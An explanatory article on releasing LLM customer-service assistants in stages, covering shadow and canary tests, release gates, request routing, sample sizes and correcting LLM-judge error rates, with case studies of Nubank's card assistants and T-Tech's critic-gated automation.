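# Gradual release of AI assistants: starting with common requests, monitoring accuracy and falling back when the assistant cannot answer

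## What a staged release controls and how it is measured

In a staged release, an organisation limits new software at first, measures how well it works, and loosens the limits as the results allow. Engineers have long released ordinary programs this way. Banks, online marketplaces and governments now do the same with assistants built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text, generates answers and can choose actions in other software. People usually use such an assistant through a chat window, where they might ask about a late bank card or a tax deadline.

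Many of these assistants replace an older kind of chatbot or work beside it. The old customer-service bot at Yelp, the site for reviews of local businesses, either offered a two-step menu or matched what the user typed to a fixed set of phrases and returned a stored answer. It had no useful answer for questions worded in unforeseen ways. The new assistant can handle such questions. It searches about 370 help articles, passes up to five of them to an LLM along with the question, and instructs the model to answer only from those articles. In a randomised comparison, its resolution rate, the share of requests closed without a human, was double the old bot's, though Yelp did not publish either rate. The model also frequently invented web links, which the old bot could not do, so Yelp's engineers added a check that every link in an answer comes from one of the retrieved articles.

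An LLM builds its answer by predicting what is likely to come next, piece by piece, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing make false answers more common. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. The wording of a guess gives the reader little warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models whose weights anyone can download, and 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". When the researchers removed the detail that identified each question's subject, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, compared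 with 39% for the complete questions.

Stronger models make fewer such errors but still make some. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones). It therefore gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. When it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. This rate varies widely between models, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4%. The test measures what a model knows unaided, whereas a company's assistant can consult documents. Assistants still often fail when they have documents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) simulates a bank's support desk with 698 documents across 21 product categories, and some of the tools the assistant needs appear only in those documents. The best score listed on Artificial Analysis'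 *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which may not cover the newest models, is 51.3%.

### What a release can limit

A release can limit who sees the assistant, which requests it handles, and what it may do without approval.

A team can limit the audience by starting with employees, a small share of customers, or one country. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build LLM systems able to take actions. The teams described releasing internally first, because errors do less harm there and colleagues are at hand to notice them. A smaller audience means that errors harm fewer people, but it doesn't lower the share of conversations that go wrong.

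Limiting which requests the assistant handles can change its error rate. The limits are set by request type, or intent, which is a group of requests with the same purpose, such as "where is my card?". In a typical service, a few common types make up much of the volume and many rare types make up the rest. Yelp sorted its requests by frequency and by the legal, financial and customer-loss risk of a mistake, and built five separate procedures. The LLM composes answers to general questions, but a user who wants to cancel a service gets a fixed text because Yelp judged the financial and legal risk of any other response too high.

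The actions an assistant may take without approval range from answering general questions to reading a customer's account to moving money. When approval is needed, its timing affects what a person can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so never sees a wrong detail in one of its later steps. Asking for approval after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control". The readiness checklist in Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, has organisations sort decisions beforehand into those that a human reviews before they take effect, those that a human reviews afterwards, and those that the system takes alone. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened.

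### From shadow test to rollback

A staged release usually begins with a shadow test, in which the new system runs on real requests while users still receive the old system's answers, so the new system's mistakes cannot harm them. Engineers compare the two sets of answers afterwards. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow tests for high-risk uses because they expose the model to the questions people really ask. However, a shadow test cannot show how a conversation with the new system would have continued, because the user replies to the old system's answer.

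In copilot mode, the model proposes and a human approves or corrects before anything takes effect. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring LLM applications, gives an invented example in *Customer support chatbot*. The model drafts a reply to each ticket, a support agent edits and sends it, and the difference between the draft and the sent text measures quality. Once that difference stays small across ticket categories and the team's opinion of the assistant is good, the assistant can reply to customers directly. Langfuse adds that a company can release only the categories that have reached this point and keep the others in copilot mode. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a similar path at the technology company T-Tech, from logging to copilot mode to selective automation, in which uncertain steps still go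 to a human.

Copilot mode requires human labour, and the amount is hard to predict from accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The difference presumably comes from how well each system's confidence identifies the cases it is about to get wrong. Reviewers also tire, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation erodes the skills that supervision needs, especially for rare events. A reviewer may therefore leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they were not paying attention, and the edit count alone cannot distinguish the two.

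A canary release gives the new version to a small share of traffic first and lets engineers return quickly to the old one. At Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, new versions start at 1–5% of traffic, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). A canary release is meant to catch breakage, while an A/B test estimates how much better or worse the new version is by assigning users at random to two versions and comparing the outcomes. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since customers who volunteer for a new assistant are unlikely to resemble those who avoid it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which discusses automatic controllers for networks, recommends that engineers run the shadow test first and divert live traffic only once they have bounded the risk.

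A release gate separates these stages. It is a threshold that a version must meet before it reaches more users, and it is fixed in advance because a team that has already seen the result can usually find a reason why it is good enough. Airbnb used gates when it replaced an assistant already in service. Two statistical refinements make a gate harder to pass by luck. The procedure in *READY or Not* (2026) uses one batch of cases to set the confidence score above which the system may act alone, then checks that score, unchanged, on 375 fresh cases. It calculates both the observed success rate and a lower confidence bound, which the true rate probably exceeds. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers how to choose among many possible rules. Experts grade a pilot batch of answers, and the organisation sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers.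 The method then tests all candidate rules together and selects the passing rule that automates the most. Testing them together guards against selecting a mediocre rule that did well by chance, which is more likely when there are many candidates.

A stop rule is a threshold that, when crossed in service, switches the feature off for the affected requests, for example all refund questions once wrong refund answers exceed 2% in a week. Rollback means returning users to the previous version, which must still run, and somebody must have practised the switch. Rollback restores the service but does not undo past damage, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, which is a good reason to let the assistant answer questions before letting it take actions.

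### When the assistant does not answer

Every limit on the assistant excludes some requests, and each of these needs a fallback. The most capable fallback is a human. A handoff, the transfer of a conversation from the assistant to a human, works well only if the human receives the conversation so far. Gupta and colleagues make this a design requirement because customers judge the whole experience. The older menu bot can also serve, and its failures are already known. A fixed procedure or prewritten text suits requests where the right response is always the same and an improvised one could do harm. If a request is merely unclear, a clarifying question may be enough, although Sadi and colleagues' result suggests that models ask far less often than they should unless designers make them. Refusal is the simplest fallback, but it leaves the user's request unresolved.

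The choice of fallback affects the published figures. A company can raise customers' satisfaction with its assistant by sending hard cases and angry customers straight to staff, as Gupta and colleagues note, but this lowers the share of requests resolved automatically. That share also depends on which requests are counted, and it can wrongly include customers who gave up without asking for a human. Langfuse therefore records abandoned conversations separately.

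### Coverage and the error rate

Coverage and error rate together describe a limited assistant better than any single score. Coverage is the share of all requests that the assistant is allowed to handle and does handle. The error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. Sadi and colleagues use the same two measures, which they call "coverage" and "selective risk", and explain that both should be reported because a system that declines every hard question will have a low error rate but be of little use.

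Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 requests. Type A makes up 30% of them, and the assistant answers it with 96% accuracy. Type B makes up 20%, with 94% accuracy, and type C makes up 10%, with 90% accuracy. Rare types make up the remaining 40%, with 70% accuracy. These accuracies are invented, but it is plausible that accuracy falls as request types become rarer. Sadi and colleagues' models missed 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones, and all five models did worse on the specialist questions. Rare types also tend to have less documentation.

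| Types released | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1,200 | 4.0% |
| A and B | 50% | 2,400 | 4.8% |
| A, B and C | 60% | 3,400 | 5.7% |
| All types | 100% | 15,400 | 15.4% |

Adding B to A doubles the number of wrong answers but barely changes the error rate, because coverage grows nearly as fast. The error rate jumps in the last row, where rare types are added. They account for 12,000 of the 15,400 errors, or 78%, but only 40% of the volume. A team that released everything at once and looked at the average would see 84.6% accuracy and might conclude that it needed a better model, even though most of the errors came from requests it could have sent elsewhere.

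### The router errs in both directions

Using the table requires telling a type A request from a rare one. A program called the router does this by reading each incoming request and deciding whether it belongs to a released type. The router can wrongly accept a request, so that the assistant answers something outside its competence. It can also turn away or misfile a request that the assistant would have handled well. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes the effects of these two mistakes at a support desk, where staff are overwhelmed by trivial cases or frustrated customers have nobody to turn to.

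Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured both kinds of mistake on a public dataset of short requests, which covers 150 types and includes 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM that received only the list of types, with a conventional classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples and with a simple word-counting baseline. The LLM caught 85.6% of the requests that fit no type, the trained classifier 58.1% and the baseline 36.4%. On requests that did fit a type, the trained classifier was the most accurate, naming the right type 96.0% of the time, against 90.7% for the baseline and 89.2% for the LLM.

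If A and B are released in the example, half of the 100,000 requests are out of bounds, and the assistant would get 26% of those wrong if it answered them. At those rates, a router that catches as many as the LLM lets 7,200 through, which adds about 1,900 wrong answers to the 2,400 the organisation had planned for. A router that catches as many as the trained classifier lets 20,950 through, which adds about 5,400. The classifier does better on the 50,000 covered requests, misplacing only 2,000 while the LLM misplaces 5,400. These estimates are rough because requests are easier to sort with two released types than with 150, but they show that a release meant to cover only two types can produce two or three times the expected number of errors.

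One remedy is to combine the two kinds of router. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system in which a fast classifier handles the requests it can classify with confidence. When its uncertainty passes a set threshold, it forwards the request and its best few guesses to an LLM, which picks one of them or labels the request out of scope. This design is meant to save time. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, the trained classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per request and the LLM took nearly a second.

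### What small samples can show

Gates and stop rules depend on graded conversations, and grading is slow. In the simplest case, no failure has been seen yet. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 1% and 300 conversations. After 300 graded conversations without a failure, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the general form, the rule of three, which puts the upper bound near 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

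A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed to support the same claim. For the 1% target at 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from about 300 trials to about 470. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives exact numbers for a looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. That target requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one failure, and 105 with two.

This kind of test suits serious, rare failures, such as showing one customer another customer's balance. It is no use for ordinary mistakes, because an assistant with 96% accuracy has almost no chance of getting through 300 conversations without one. It would make about 12, and the organisation could conclude only that the true error rate is between 2.3% and 6.9%.

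Comparing two versions takes far more data. Suppose the present assistant errs in 4% of conversations and the team wants to know whether a new one errs in 5%. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 reflects the conventional standards of 95% confidence and 80% power, power being the chance of noticing a difference that really exists. The answer is about 6,700 conversations per group. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it quadruples the sample. Commey's rule of thumb for a coarser question, a difference of five percentage points, is 400 to 600 test cases per version.

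At 100 graded conversations a day in each group, the 300 take three days and the 6,700 take 67. Commey's practical advice for changes to an LLM's instructions is to expose 5–10% of traffic, watch response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and roll back immediately if quality drops. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would collect between 50 and 200 in that time. Two hundred are enough to detect that the assistant has stopped working or that errors have roughly doubled, say from 4% to between 8% and 9%, but not that they have risen from 4% to 5%. To collect 6,700 conversations in two days from 10% of its traffic, a service would need more than 33,000 a day. The advice is therefore sound for catching breakage, but 48 hours without a visible problem does not prove that quality is unchanged.

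Sample size also gives the best technical argument for starting with common requests, because graded examples of them accumulate fastest, while many rare types may never have enough. If graders check 100 randomly chosen conversations a day, 30 of them are type A, so that type reaches 300 in ten days. If the 40,000 rare requests split evenly among 400 types, each type appears only 100 times in the 100,000 conversations, so the organisation could grade every one and still not reach 300 for any rare type.

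### Correcting an automated grader

Since people cannot grade thousands of conversations a week, organisations use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. Judges also make mistakes, and Commey lists biases towards long answers, a confident tone and the output of models from the judge's own family. The share of answers a judge flags as wrong can therefore differ from the true share of wrong answers.

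Two properties of the judge allow a correction. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The flagged answers consist of wrong ones caught and right ones accused:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

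With 12% of answers flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, 93 are wrong and the judge catches 75 of those, and it accuses 45 of the 907 right ones. More than a third of its flags are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. (They write it for the share of correct answers, which has the same form with the two properties exchanged.)

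Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set of answers that humans have also graded. Lee and colleagues' main practical point is that the result should include the uncertainty in this set. In the example, suppose the humans graded 100 wrong and 100 right answers. Even with unlimited judged conversations, their variance formula then puts the true error rate at 9.3%, plus or minus about five points. That range is too wide to settle whether a version passes a 6% gate. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most answers are right and a small error in the specificity adds up across them. Grading 400 right answers instead of 100 narrows the margin to just under three points.

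The correction can also mislead when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. This value equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, and Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a small value magnifies every error in the formula's inputs. The risk is greatest when a team calibrates the judge on one model's answers and reuses the figures for another's, as it might when comparing an old assistant with its replacement. In a test on biology questions, the same judge's denominator was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing a calibration there could make the better model appear worse, with misleadingly high confidence, so each new version of the assistant needs its own human-graded sample.

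### Is it right to start narrow?

The case for starting narrow rests on the 12,000 errors in the last row of the table, how quickly common types yield evidence, and how easily a small release can be reversed. It is stronger when wrong answers cost more. Suppose that each right answer from the assistant saves one unit of staff time and each wrong answer costs *w* units in repair work, compensation or lost custom, while the fallback would have got the request right. Releasing a type with accuracy *a* is then worthwhile only if *a* exceeds *w* × (1 − *a*). This holds when *w* is below 24 for type A, about 16 for type B, 9 for type C and 2.3 for the rare types. An organisation should therefore release every type if *w* is 2, only A, B and C if *w* is 5, and only A if *w* is 20. A bank and a film-recommendation service can both be right to stage their releases differently.

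The calculation also assumes a good fallback. Where the alternative is a two-day queue, or nobody at all at night, a correct answer is worth more than a unit of staff time, and delay also harms users. If the organisation stops at type A, 70,000 requests go to the fallback, and the assistant would have answered 55,800 of them correctly. Their delay is easy to overlook because those users do not appear in any error count.

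Users also cannot tell what a narrow assistant covers, because they can type any question into an empty text box, which doesn't list its options as a menu does. Someone who gets an instant answer about a card and then asks about a dead parent's account is refused or put in a queue without knowing why the two requests are treated differently. Designers can list the covered topics above the box, but this brings back some of the menu that the LLM was supposed to replace.

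The most direct objection to gradual release is that success with one type of request is often weak evidence about the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared 28 models on simulated office work in July. GPT-5.5 came first in customer service and 20th in the part of the test called Teams, while Mistral Medium 3.5, 18th overall, came fourth in handling email. A shadow test on the next type answers part of the objection, because it gathers data on that type before any user depends on it. Types already in service have to pass their gates again when the system is changed to suit another type, because the change can break them. In Commey's experiments, stricter instructions about output format helped models extract data from documents, but adding generic rules to one model's prompt cut its passes on a task of answering from cited sources from 26 to 9 out of 30.

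## Nubank: launching one common request type at a time

Nubank, the Latin American digital bank, gives each area of customer service its own assistant, with separate instructions, tools and tests, so a change that helps with debt questions is unlikely to break answers about cards. The bank had about 135 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia in 2026, according to *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), a conference talk by a Nubank engineer and a supplier of testing software.

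Gupta and colleagues give the most detail about the assistant that answers "Where is my card?", one of the bank's most frequent requests. In a post on Nubank's engineering blog, Gupta and Braithwaite explain the general policy of giving assistants frequent, predictable cases so that staff can concentrate on complex ones. Late cards are predictable enough for staff to have a written procedure for them. The request is still hard to handle because the assistant has to read live tracking data, ask different questions about different kinds of address, and avoid promising a wrong delivery date.

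### From a staff procedure to a routine

The engineers turned the staff procedure into a routine, an ordered list of steps in the model's instructions. The assistant greets the customer, identifies the problem, retrieves the tracking data, and compares the card's progress with the expected delivery time. It then asks questions suited to the address, such as whether there is a concierge or how to access an apartment building. If the problem remains, it offers a replacement card.

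The model carries out these steps with three tools, which are small programs it can call. One retrieves the customer's identity, address and account details. Another queries the order system for the tracking status, the expected date and any confirmation of delivery. The third orders a replacement card to be sent to the same address or a new one. Nubank requires that repeated calls to a tool that takes actions have no further effect. Otherwise, the customer could receive two cards if the model gets no clear reply and tries again.

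An early version relied on the model to check the status, verify the address and order the replacement, in that order. Gupta and Braithwaite report that it often got the order wrong or stopped partway. The engineers moved these steps into ordinary code, which runs them in the same order every time, and left the model to decide when to start. They also cut each tool's output to the fields the model needs, since irrelevant details can mislead it.

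### Eleven versions, each with more to do

The first version, V0, could only look up help articles and transfer the customer to a human. It could explain how card delivery works but could not find a particular card. Later versions added the routine, the tools for tracking and customer data, and a check that passes frustrated customers to staff early. Nubank then let the assistant order replacement cards, after which the most common solution no longer needed a human. Other changes specified which tools the model should prefer and limited the length of its replies.

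Each version started at 1% of traffic, and the engineers then raised the share. Nubank therefore limited the audience, the request type and the permitted actions together. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same bank, lists four of the deployed versions, and the permitted actions also widen from version to version. The earliest of the four had tools for looking up a customer's delivery. The next could select the right card and refuse a second replacement soon after the first, and the last could change the registered delivery address. Leaving the address until last makes sense, because the assistant can correct a wrong answer in its next message but cannot recall a card already in the post.

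The assistant hands the conversation to a human when the request falls outside its routine, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in its proposed answer is low. Missing data is the easiest to detect because a failed lookup leaves a record. Low confidence is the hardest, since models often give wrong answers without any sign of uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues publish neither a confidence threshold nor a method for calculating confidence.

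Two of the versions differed mainly in the underlying model, and comparing them shows why a model upgrade needs its own release. GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's data before replying without being told to. GPT-5 followed instructions more literally and replied without looking anything up. Adding an instruction to call the tools first fixed this. The GPT-5 version then failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every criterion except conciseness, and did better with customers.

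### How Nubank built its judges

Customers rarely answer surveys, and their answers arrive late, so Nubank uses LLM judges to grade every conversation. The card-delivery assistant has five judges, each grading one criterion as pass or fail. To build the judges, three operations analysts labelled sample conversations and wrote down their reasons, and the majority decided each label. The samples ranged from 90 to 888 conversations per criterion.

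The engineers wrote a short prompt for each judge by hand, then improved it with a program called GEPA. GEPA has a stronger model read the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' reasons and propose new wording. It tries the new wording on labelled conversations, keeps the better prompts, and repeats this about 500 times. The engineers measured the final accuracy on the 30% of conversations that GEPA never used.

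The judge that checks address collection first had a handwritten prompt of about 12 lines. With that prompt, it failed the assistant for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card. With the optimised prompt, which has about 80 lines, the judge checks in turn whether the customer needs a replacement, whether the bank will post a physical card, and whether the customer has confirmed the address on file. If the address is new, and only then, the judge checks that the assistant asked for the street, number, city, state and postal code, and for at least one further detail such as an apartment number.

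| What the judge checks | Accuracy if it always gave the most common label | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to replace a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collection of address details | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery-data check | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Optimisation helped every judge, but unevenly. The handwritten address judge did worse than one that ignores the conversation and always gives the same label. The optimised version labelled 24 of 27 test conversations correctly, which looks excellent, but the sample is small. The delivery-data judge rose from 58% to 73% and still mislabels more than a quarter of conversations. If it errs equally often on good and bad conversations, a real improvement of ten points between two versions of the assistant would show up as less than five points. Gupta and colleagues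 publish no accuracy for the fifth judge, which checks whether the assistant completely resolved the request. That criterion is probably the closest to what customers care about.

### Judges can agree and be wrong

Nubank also tested whether different models gave the same verdicts when they used the same judge prompt. It measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

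κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose passes and failures are equally common, so two judges guessing at random would agree half the time. If two real judges agree on 90% of conversations, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On the criterion about replacing cards, agreement between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0.00 with the handwritten prompt, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With the optimised prompt, kappa rose to 0.745. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, reached 0.950. The optimised wording made the task less ambiguous.

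Nubank's own figures show that two judges can agree and both be wrong. Passes and failures were almost equally common in this sample, so a kappa of 0.745 means that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini disagreed on about 13% of conversations. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 18%. When two judges disagree about a pass or a fail, exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreements account for at most 13 of those 18 percentage points. On the remaining 5% or more of conversations, both models gave the same wrong verdict.

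Adding models does not remove the mistakes they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Nubank's panel was less varied. All seven models in the comparison come from OpenAI, although Gupta and colleagues describe the verdicts as stable across vendors.

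Other studies have found the same pattern in tasks closer to Nubank's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models grade essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human graders. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a legal document answered a search query in Brazilian Portuguese, the language of Nubank's largest market. Agreement (kappa) was 0.63 to 0.91 among the models, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and a human expert.

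Fernandes and colleagues also found that the models, although too generous, often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, at least on two of the four measures. This favours Nubank's approach, because a team choosing between versions of an assistant mainly needs the right order. The order can still be wrong if the judge is more lenient towards one version than another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, and that this especially benefits models from its own provider. Nubank's judge and the models in its card-delivery assistant all came from OpenAI. The detailed criteria probably reduce the danger, since the judge checks whether the assistant followed a procedure and does not have to work out the answer itself. But only the analysts' labels can show whether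 a shared mistake remains.

### Results with customers

Nubank's A/B tests use two main measures. The satisfaction score is a transactional net promoter score, which comes from a survey after the conversation that asks whether the customer would recommend the service. It is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to 100. The self-service rate is Nubank's name for the resolution rate. Gupta and colleagues report these results for five assistants, in percentage points:

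| Assistant | Change in satisfaction score | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Satisfaction rose for all five, by an average of 26 points. Each gain depends heavily on the starting point. The card-delivery figure is relative to V0, which could not look up a card, so it measures what the routine and tools added to a very limited assistant. It does not show how much an LLM improves on a good conventional system.

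The debt assistant, which finds overdue loans and presents repayment plans, improved the most but still scored 23.6 points below the human experts. If the gain and the gap are comparable figures, its predecessor was more than 60 points below them. Debt conversations require calculations across several offers and tact with people in difficulty. The assistant works within existing regulated processes that have human oversight and a way to contest decisions.

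Self-service fell only for the product explainer, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to temporary failures in some requests to the LLM. They do not give a result that excludes those failures. They also publish no confidence intervals for the five assistants, so the smaller changes, including this fall and the debt assistant's 2.9-point rise, may be due to chance.

### Do offline scores predict live results?

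Nubank's method depends on a link between the judges' scores before release and customers' reactions afterwards. Gupta and colleagues found that, across versions V0 to V10, those in which the judges found fewer failures had higher customer satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37. V6 barely improved on either measure.

Eleven versions is a small sample, and the versions are not independent, because the engineers built each on what they had learned from earlier ones. Some of the changes were also very large. The ability to replace a card, for example, would probably both reduce judged failures and please customers, so the link could come mostly from a few such additions. If so, it would be little evidence of whether the judges can detect the effect of a small change in wording.

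The engineers also used the judges' scores to exclude weak versions before any customer saw them. This protects customers, but if the judges rejected a version that customers would have liked, the mistake would not appear in the comparison because that version never went live. Nubank could find such mistakes by occasionally releasing a harmless but low-scoring version to a small share of traffic.

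The size of the link also differs between assistants. With the debt assistant, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. With the credit-limit assistant, failures to use account-specific information fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. A team that learned the relationship from card delivery would have predicted both results badly, so each new request type needs its own live test, even when the judges for the previous type worked well.

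### Widening to other card requests

Nubank later replaced the card-delivery assistant with a card-management assistant, which handles more kinds of card requests. The new assistant started with the old one's prompts and tools. Before a live test, Alcobaça and colleagues tested five versions in simulated conversations, in which one model played the customer and the tools returned invented data. Unlike a shadow test, a simulation can show how the conversation continues, because the simulated customer responds to the new assistant's replies.

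A judge checked whether the assistant had transferred customers to a human unnecessarily. The starting version failed in 22.4% of conversations. Three of the four revisions did worse, failing in 28.8% to 34.0%, and the last reduced the rate to 16.0%. Because the conversations were simulated, no customers were exposed to the three apparent setbacks.

The live A/B test compared the card-management assistant with the card-delivery assistant it was to replace. Self-service rose by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 5.7) and satisfaction by 36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6). Nubank then opened the assistant to its customers in Brazil. In a later test, the engineers replaced its model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download. They had chosen Qwen3.5 after more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations. It had failed to retrieve a card's status 35.2% of the time,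 against 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so they revised its prompt before the live test. Self-service rose by another 8.8 points. Satisfaction changed by −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6), so a small fall is possible.

The simulation is useful for finding faults, but the evidence that it ranks versions correctly is thin. Alcobaça and colleagues compared judged failures in simulated and real conversations for only four versions of the card-delivery assistant. The correlation was 0.74, and the simulation put five of the six possible pairs in the right order. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19.

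Simulation seems to have made development faster. Ten versions of the card-delivery assistant took 212 days, while five versions of the card-management assistant took 22, so the average version was developed 4.8 times as fast. Rajpal and Gupta report a 20-fold speed-up but do not define what they measured. Even 4.8 probably overstates the effect of simulation, because the card-management versions started from finished prompts and tools, while the card-delivery versions had to wait for results from real customers.

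### Satisfaction, self-service and the comparison with humans

The trade-off between satisfaction and self-service, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, also distorts a comparison with human staff. Suppose that 80 of 100 customers have easy problems and 20 have hard ones. The assistant would score 70 on the easy cases and 10 on the hard ones, while staff would score 80 and 30. If the assistant keeps every case, its score is 58. If it hands over all the hard ones, its score is 70 and the staff's is 30, because staff now see only hard cases. The assistant appears to be 40 points ahead, although staff are better at both kinds of problem. (These numbers are invented.)

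Self-service rose for four of the five assistants, so Nubank's gains did not come simply from handing more customers to staff. In the card-delivery assistant, the frustration check increased handovers and the replacement-card tool reduced them, but the published figures show only the combined effect.

The comparison with human experts is less reliable. Nubank measures satisfaction separately for assistants and experts, and the experts receive the conversations that the assistants could not finish. Those customers have harder problems on average and may already be annoyed. On the same mix of cases, the experts would probably be further ahead than the table shows.

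The published gaps are also hard to reconcile with one another. In the table, card delivery is 10 points below the human experts and card management is 1.1 points below. But card management scored 36.7 points higher than card delivery in the live test, which would put it almost 27 points above the experts if all the figures shared a baseline. The baselines evidently differ, possibly because the live test included wider card requests that the older assistant could not handle, or because the experts' score came from different requests or a different period.

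In the 2026 talk, Gupta said that several assistants had since overtaken the human experts, but gave no figures. A fair test would assign customers at random to the assistant or directly to staff, then compare the two groups. Customers whom the assistant handed over to staff would still count as part of the assistant's group.

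## T-Tech: automating only the steps a second model approves

Nubank's assistant hands a conversation to a human when its confidence is low, but the bank has not published how it calculates confidence. T-Tech, a Russian technology company, has published its method. Its system handles customer support on the same screens as human operators. Before each step that could affect a customer, a second model, called the critic, scores the proposed step. If the score is high enough, the system carries out the step. Otherwise, an operator takes over.

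T-Tech is part of T-Technologies, a group with 54 million customers according to IntelliNews' *T-Technologies announces IFRS financial results for 4Q25 and FY 2025*. The group includes T-Bank, which CIPR's *T-Technologies* ranks second in Russia by number of retail customers. The bank's support service receives about 19 million requests a month. CNews' *«Т-Банк» запустил ИИ-сотрудника для решения сложных сценариев клиентского обслуживания* (2026) describes an "AI employee", launched by the bank in August, that learns from specialists' work and uses their internal systems. This AI employee may be a version of the system in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*.

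### From recordings to automation

Operators work in a program that shows the chat, the customer's products and a library of procedures with forms and buttons. In the logging stage, T-Tech records the operators' work for about a week, or for at least one business cycle. Each record contains a text description of the screen, the last 30 chat messages, and the action the operator took next. After masking personal data, the engineers train an LLM to predict that action. They use Qwen2.5, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, because it is fast enough for live service. The model learns the bank's procedures by copying the operators, so nobody has to write them down as rules.

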